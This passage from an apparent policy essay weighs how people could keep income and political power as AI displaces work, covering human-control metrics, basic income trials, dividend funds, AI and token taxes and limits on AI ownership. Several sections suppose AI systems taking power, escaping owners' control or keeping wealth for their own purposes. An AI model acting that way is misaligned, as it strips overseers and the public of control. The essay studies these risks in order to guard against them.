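The simplest measure is the share of spending that no person approves. It should count only payments for which software chose the amount or the recipient, since software has no real discretion over a direct debit for a gas bill. If a company spends $100 million a year, and $30 million of that goes on payments that software chose without a person's approval, the share is 30 per cent. A rising share would show that firms were moving from the first step to the second.

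A manager who approves 400 of an AI system's orders a day may have little real control over its spending. An auditor could test this by slipping in 100 orders with obvious faults, such as a price ten times too high. If managers catch 90 of them, they still control the spending, but if they catch only five, the company should treat most of the spending they approved as if no human had approved it.

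A firm's owners could hold a drill to find out whether it had reached the fourth step. They would try to stop all payments and move the assets without the AI's help, and record how much they recovered and how long it took. A firm that recovered 99 per cent within a day would be safe for now. If the share fell from year to year, or if the owners refused to hold the drill because the business couldn't survive it, they would be losing control.

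Governments could count the companies with no identifiable human owner and add up their assets, though many couldn't do this today. In March 2025 the United States stopped requiring American companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, so a company of the kind Bayern describes could exist there without appearing in any federal statistics.

Sales between AI-run companies would help show whether AI ownership of resources and the falling need for people were reinforcing each other. If these companies sold more to one another while total pay per adult fell, machines would be replacing people as customers as well as workers. If the companies' payments to human workers grew instead, AI-held wealth would be sustaining demand for some people's work.

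## Proposals to protect people's income and political power

People whose work had lost its value would need another source of income and a way to stop others from cutting it off. Most proposals meet only one of these needs. The table shows who would pay for each proposal, who could later revoke it, and whether it would help if AI systems held power instead of a human elite.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who could revoke it | If AI systems held the power |
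|---|---|---|---|
| **Income:** basic income | Taxpayers | Any later government | Helps only if the state can still tax AI-run wealth |
| **Income:** public fund that pays dividends | The public, which gives up other uses of the money | The legislature, unless the constitution protects the payments | Helps only if companies still pay their shareholders |
| **Revenue:** tax on AI use | Customers and AI companies | The legislature, perhaps under foreign pressure | Fails if the systems run on computers that nobody inspects |
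| **Revenue:** taxes on spending, later on AI capital | Consumers, later AI systems or their owners | The legislature | Economists designed the last stage for this case, but someone has to collect |
| **Ownership:** shares for everyone | Taxpayers or donors | The state, by seizing shares, or holders, by selling them | Helps no more than a dividend fund |
| **Ownership:** public computing | Taxpayers | The government that runs it | Helps if people can still switch the machines off |
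| **Political power:** constitutional rights | Whoever the rights restrain | A large majority, or the leaders of a coup | Helps only if the systems obey the courts |
| **Political power:** offices reserved for people | The public, through slower decisions | The legislature | Helps if office-holders can check the advice they get |
| **Political power:** limits on automated forces | Armies and police, through higher costs | The government, possibly in secret | Helps, because software controls fewer weapons |
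| **Control over AI:** ban on AI ownership | Firms that would profit by delegating more | The legislature | Helps if it comes before AI systems control much |
| **Control over AI:** measures of human influence | Firms and governments that collect the data | Whoever publishes them | Helps only as a warning |

### Basic income and dividend funds

The best American evidence on basic income comes from a trial by the non-profit OpenResearch, which Sam Altman helped to fund. For three years from late 2020, it gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to 2,000 others. Researchers chose at random who got the larger sum. The people who got $1,000 worked one or two hours a week less on average than the others. They felt less stressed in the first year but not in the second.

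In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised adults in 44 villages about 75 cents a day for twelve years. After roughly two years, they worked as much in total as people in 100 villages without payments, though many had left wage jobs to run small businesses.

Both trials address the fear that people who receive money will stop working, but this would matter much less if nobody needed their work. Neither trial can show what would happen if a whole country lived on such payments, or whether a government would keep making them.

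Iran has tried something closer to that. When it cut energy subsidies in December 2010, it began paying nearly everyone about $45 a month, more than a quarter of a typical household's income. Economists who studied the scheme found no overall drop in how much people worked. But the government left the amount unchanged for more than a decade, and inflation eroded most of its value without a repeal.

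Alaska has paid a dividend to almost every resident since 1982, from a fund that invests part of the state's oil income. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, though the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend has mostly been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, which is too little to live on.

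Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the dividend money, cutting each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. His successor promised to restore the full amount, but legislators have usually paid far less than the old formula would give, and the 2025 dividend was $1,000. Even a very popular payment that nearly all voters receive can shrink when legislators can spend the money on something else.

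Paying every American adult what OpenResearch paid would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or three fifths of federal revenue in 2025. A fund that paid out 4 per cent of its value each year would need $80 trillion to cover this, more than all listed American companies were worth that year. If the fund owned a tenth of those companies, it could pay each adult about $1,000 a year. If AI made the companies ten times as valuable, the same stake would pay about $10,000. A public fund would therefore pay most when people are most likely to need it, provided it owns shares in the companies that make the profits.

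In late 2025, the Marshall Islands began paying each resident citizen a basic income of about $200 every three months. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States financed. Few other countries without AI companies have a similar claim on a rich country's money.

### Wellbeing without work

Money alone might not be enough for people to live well. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, September 2026), a review by Google DeepMind staff, compares five groups: unemployed people, lottery winners, retired people, citizens of Gulf states and financially dependent spouses. The studies come from OECD countries, China, India and the Gulf. The reviewers gave priority to meta-analyses, surveys that follow the same people for years, and natural experiments such as factory closures. They selected studies using their own judgement instead of a fixed protocol, so another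 team might have chosen different ones.

People who lose their jobs involuntarily become less satisfied with their lives, and their mental and physical health suffers. Lost income explains only part of this. Retired people are generally content if they chose to stop working. Unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, although neither their income nor their routine has changed. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from failing to do what others expect. Most lottery winners keep working after large wins, which suggests that they value work for more than the pay.

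In 2001, most Gulf states employed more than 60 per cent of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent. According to Chan and colleagues, such jobs can keep people satisfied but also make them dependent on the state. Similarly, dependent spouses tend to do well if the arrangement suits them, but they may find it harder to leave a bad relationship.

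The review concludes that purely material help such as basic income is valuable but "highly insufficient", because people also need choice and worthwhile things to do. But none of the five groups lived in a society where hardly anyone's work was needed. If nobody expected anyone to work, the shame of unemployment might fade. That could take a long time, since 67 per cent of respondents in an American poll cited in the review said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

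### Taxes when wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how governments could raise money after wages stop being a large part of the economy. They find that the revenue a government can get from taxing labour, as a share of output, tends to zero as capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote their formula for the maximum:

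maximum labour tax revenue / output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε describes how strongly the tax reduces taxable work. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of output when capital receives 40 per cent of income, just under 10 per cent when it receives 90 per cent, and 1 per cent when it receives 99 per cent.

Korinek and Lockwood want governments to rely mainly on taxing consumption once machines do most work but people still do most of the spending. The tax also applies to existing wealth when people spend it. With a 25 per cent tax on purchases, someone with $1 million in savings can buy only $800,000 worth of goods. If the rate stays constant, the tax doesn't discourage new investment, because people pay only when they spend. If the government divides the revenue equally, most people get back more than they pay.

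But owners who reinvest their profits pay nothing until they spend them. A billionaire who lives modestly and keeps buying data centres could become far more powerful. The system might support the public's income for years while doing little about the concentration of wealth that Amodei fears.

In the last stage of the plan, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources for purposes unrelated to human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing them to harvesting a forest, where cutting more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4 per cent.

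For example, suppose AI capital worth 100 grows by 10 per cent a year. If people took all the growth, they would receive 10 every year. If they took 4 per cent of the capital, they would receive 4 in the first year, but the payment would grow by about 6 per cent a year and pass 10 after 16 years. The model shows how much people should take, but it assumes that they are still able to take it, and a government that had lost control of the machines could not collect the 4 per cent.

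*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) puts more weight on who owns the hardware. Software is easy to copy, so in the paper's model computers and robots become the scarce input, and their owners eventually receive nearly all income. The paper concludes that only policies that share this income can keep reducing inequality. Examples are a basic income funded by capital taxes and "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a stake in capital. Ownership in the United States is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, incomes before redistribution score 0.42, wealth 0.75 and shares in listed companies above 0.9.

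The two groups of economists differ over timing. Korinek and Lockwood warn that taxing computers and robots too early would discourage firms from building them. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave people's preferences and the structure of markets unspecified, so their framework can't show how much such a tax would discourage firms. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider manual jobs.

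Growiec and colleagues also point out that income kept by an autonomous AI affects inequality within a country in the same way as income that goes abroad. If a country's AI earns 100, residents have 40 to share whether the other 60 goes to foreign owners or an AI system keeps it. This is why they limit their main conclusion to a world where AI is aligned with people.

### A tax on tokens

A token tax would be a charge on the pieces of text that AI models process. Irwin and colleagues want AI companies to pay a percentage of each customer's bill to the country where the customer lives. Kenya could then tax Kenyans' use of an American model, even if the data centre was in Virginia.

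The company that runs the data centre would count the tokens and report the tax. If it couldn't verify the count, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model generated its answers. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two methods do not yet work reliably, so for now a government would need the audits, which companies would resist because they expose trade secrets.

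AI companies could evade a token tax by under-reporting tokens, especially those a model uses for hidden reasoning, or by claiming to have used a cheaper model. The same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another, so tax rates would have to vary by language to avoid penalising some speakers. A firm that ran an open model on its own computers could escape the tax altogether. Irwin and colleagues suggest looking into an international register of advanced chips, but many governments would have to cooperate.

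Countries with leading AI companies might also object to a token tax. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A group of countries as large as the European Union would be harder to pressure. No country appears to have adopted a token tax by October 2026.

Like Korinek and Lockwood, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final customers, so as not to discourage businesses from investing. This is the token tax's most important limit, because a retailer that replaced 500 office staff with AI would pay no token tax, while a student who used a chatbot for homework would. The government could recover some money by taxing what the retailer's customers buy, but the token tax itself would neither slow the replacement of workers nor directly make up for the income tax they had paid.

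Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing calculations, because a company that halved the computing needed for 1,000 tokens would also halve its tax on calculations. But their token tax is a percentage of the customer's bill. If competition forced the company to pass on its savings, revenue from the token tax would also fall by half, unless customers used more.

### Shares and public computing

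Governments could also give people shares directly. In July 2025 Congress passed a law that puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7 per cent a year, the $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 after 18 years. That is far too little to live on, but it would grow faster if AI made companies much more profitable.

Shares that people can sell may not stay widely held. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group controlled much of the country's most valuable industry. A national fund in which people cannot sell their stakes avoids this problem, but it gives them less control over their money.

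Companies can promise to share exceptional profits through what Korinek and Lockwood call windfall clauses. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and intended any excess to benefit humanity. It removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, which left its non-profit foundation with about a quarter of the company. The foundation could still become extremely rich, but the case shows that a company can change such a promise before any windfall arrives.

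Public computing would give people or local institutions direct use of AI. Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of computing power that they could use, sell or give away. In September 2025 California passed a law to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. A cluster could keep a university or a clinic from depending on one company, but anyone with a right to use machines in someone else's data centre would still depend on the agreement with whoever runs it.

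### Dependence on the state

Kulveit and his co-authors warn that redistribution could shift the burden from the economy to the state. If a government taxes AI companies and pays its citizens, they rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. A tax office can collect $10,000 from a worker only if she has a job, but a benefits office could punish her for joining a protest just by stopping her payments. Everyone's income would depend on a state that AI may be making less accountable.

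The best reply is that refusing to redistribute would not make people independent. Without wages, they would depend on charity from owners, whose property also depends on the state's police and courts. State payments are harder to use as a threat if everyone gets the same amount, officials cannot suspend them, and people also receive money from other sources, such as local government or shares in their own names. To punish one protester, the government would then have to break the law openly or cut everyone's income.

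Pensioners in rich democracies depend on the state and still have political power. But their governments answer to voters and courts, so their example is much less convincing when applied to a government that has automated forces and no longer fears its voters.

### Drago and Laine's programme

Drago and Laine doubt that basic income is enough, partly because its recipients would have no power over whoever paid it. They also doubt that governments could afford it in time. Many governments already have heavy debts, and the American Social Security fund was on course to run out in 2033. Growth fast enough to pay for a widespread basic income might come only with general-purpose robots, perhaps years after office jobs had disappeared. Many high earners might also resent receiving the same payment as everyone else and losing any prospect of rising further.

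They therefore want people to stay economically useful for as long as possible. Their programme has three parts, which they call "avert, diffuse, democratize".

They start with averting disasters, because a frightened public might let the government put all powerful AI under one authority, which would then control the economy. They recommend screening DNA orders, testing wastewater for new diseases, using AI to rewrite insecure software, and researching alignment. Governments would fund crash programmes modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid vaccines.

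Diffusing AI means building tools that people direct, along with cheap open models and computers that people control. Later, everyone would have an AI that closely matched their judgement and local knowledge. It would earn money for its user, and the government would tax that income, so it would still depend on its citizens for revenue.

Drago and Laine propose strengthening democracy through limits on campaign money, stronger laws against corruption, and courts and legislatures fast enough to check a government that uses AI. They also want governments to prepare for people who can't earn a living. One option is a public fund that owns stakes in highly automated companies and must pay citizens a fixed percentage.

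Unlike basic income, the programme deals directly with the loss of leverage. If alignment worked, AI that served millions of separate users would also make it harder for a small elite or a single AI system to take control. But it isn't clear why anyone would pay for a particular person's AI. If a million people offered the services of much the same model, competition would push the price down to the cost of running it. People would earn more than that only if they knew something others didn't or owned something scarce, such as the computer that runs the model.

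Drago and Laine admit that making people more productive is not a permanent solution, but they expect it to gain time. In April 2025 they estimated that AI was almost seven years from reliably completing tasks that take a person a month. They assumed that the length of task AI can handle doubles about every seven months, as the research group METR had found. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that pace, the same progress would take about three years, so the programme may have much less time to work.

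### Rights, human offices and armed forces

Drago and Laine suggest that constitutions could require governments to meet people's basic needs. South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to adequate housing. In 2000 the country's highest court ruled in favour of Irene Grootboom, who had been living in a shack, and ordered the government to do more for people in desperate need. She died in 2008, still without a proper house. A constitutional right gives people a legal claim, but they still depend on the government to carry out the court's judgment.

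Laws can also reserve some decisions for people. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including some used to decide who receives public benefits, though the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027. This oversight helps only if officials have the time and knowledge to disagree with the software's results.

Limits on automated forces would preserve soldiers' and police officers' ability to refuse an order. If the law let each officer control at most ten armed drones, a ruler who wanted to use 10,000 of them against a city would need 1,000 officers to agree. But a ruler planning a coup could secretly remove the limit from the software, so inspectors from outside the chain of command would have to check it regularly.

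In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a United Nations resolution that called for further talks on autonomous weapons. The talks had not produced a treaty by October 2026, and they mainly concern war, so a treaty might not cover how police use these weapons in their own country. Local pressure has sometimes worked faster. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy that let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed it a week later after protests.

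### Limits on what AI can own

Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on company boards, or holding senior executive posts. They want the ban in place before companies have much to gain by breaking it. The Ohio and Missouri bills would enact part of this ban. Salib and Goldstein would object that AI systems that own nothing have less to lose from a conflict with people.

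Kulveit and his co-authors also consider limits on AI ownership, but they expect such rules to be stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get around a rule the more profit it prevents. So they want governments to measure human influence as well. They suggest tracking how much of the economy's income goes to AI, separately from labour and capital, and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They would also track how complex laws become and how much of what people read and watch is made by machines.

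Without such measures, a country might not notice that it was losing control until it was too late to act, though the measures don't protect anyone by themselves. They would help whether the power was going to a few owners or to AI systems.

### Acting while people still have leverage

Drago and Laine argue that people should secure these protections now, while they can still strike, vote and refuse orders. Political change takes time, and a country that became aware of full automation and went through it within one election cycle could react chaotically. Irwin and colleagues likewise want governments to pass taxes on AI before those governments lose their incentive to care about citizens. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of why elites share power supports this view.

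The main objection is that early action could be expensive and the forecasts could be wrong. Growiec and colleagues accept that AI's economic effects outside a few uses, such as coding, have so far been disappointing. If organisations take decades to adapt, as Narayanan expects, a heavy tax on AI in 2026 would delay cheaper services and better medicine to prevent a distant problem. A mistaken constitutional rule would also be hard to remove.

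The objection is much stronger against some proposals than others. A government that buys shares at the market price still owns them if AI disappoints. Keeping people in charge of weapons has few drawbacks while armies still consist mainly of people. A tax on computing has an economic cost every year, and Korinek and Lockwood would delay it until autonomous AI dominates the economy. For now, they suggest public investment funds, wider share ownership and better collection of consumption taxes.

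Governments could also pass expensive measures now that would take effect only if a set condition were met. For example, a law could raise taxes on AI capital and start paying a dividend if wages fell below a certain share of national income for two years in a row. The law would cost almost nothing if that never happened. Irwin and colleagues suggest a similar condition for token taxes, which would begin only when AI profits passed a threshold. The condition should not be a fall in wage levels, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages can stay high until shortly before they collapse.

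A later government could still repeal such a law just before it took effect, when owners would have the most to gain from stopping it. The threshold should therefore be high enough for payments to start while many people still have jobs and can strike. Small payments from the beginning would also help, because voters are more likely to defend money they already receive than money promised for an economy they have never seen.
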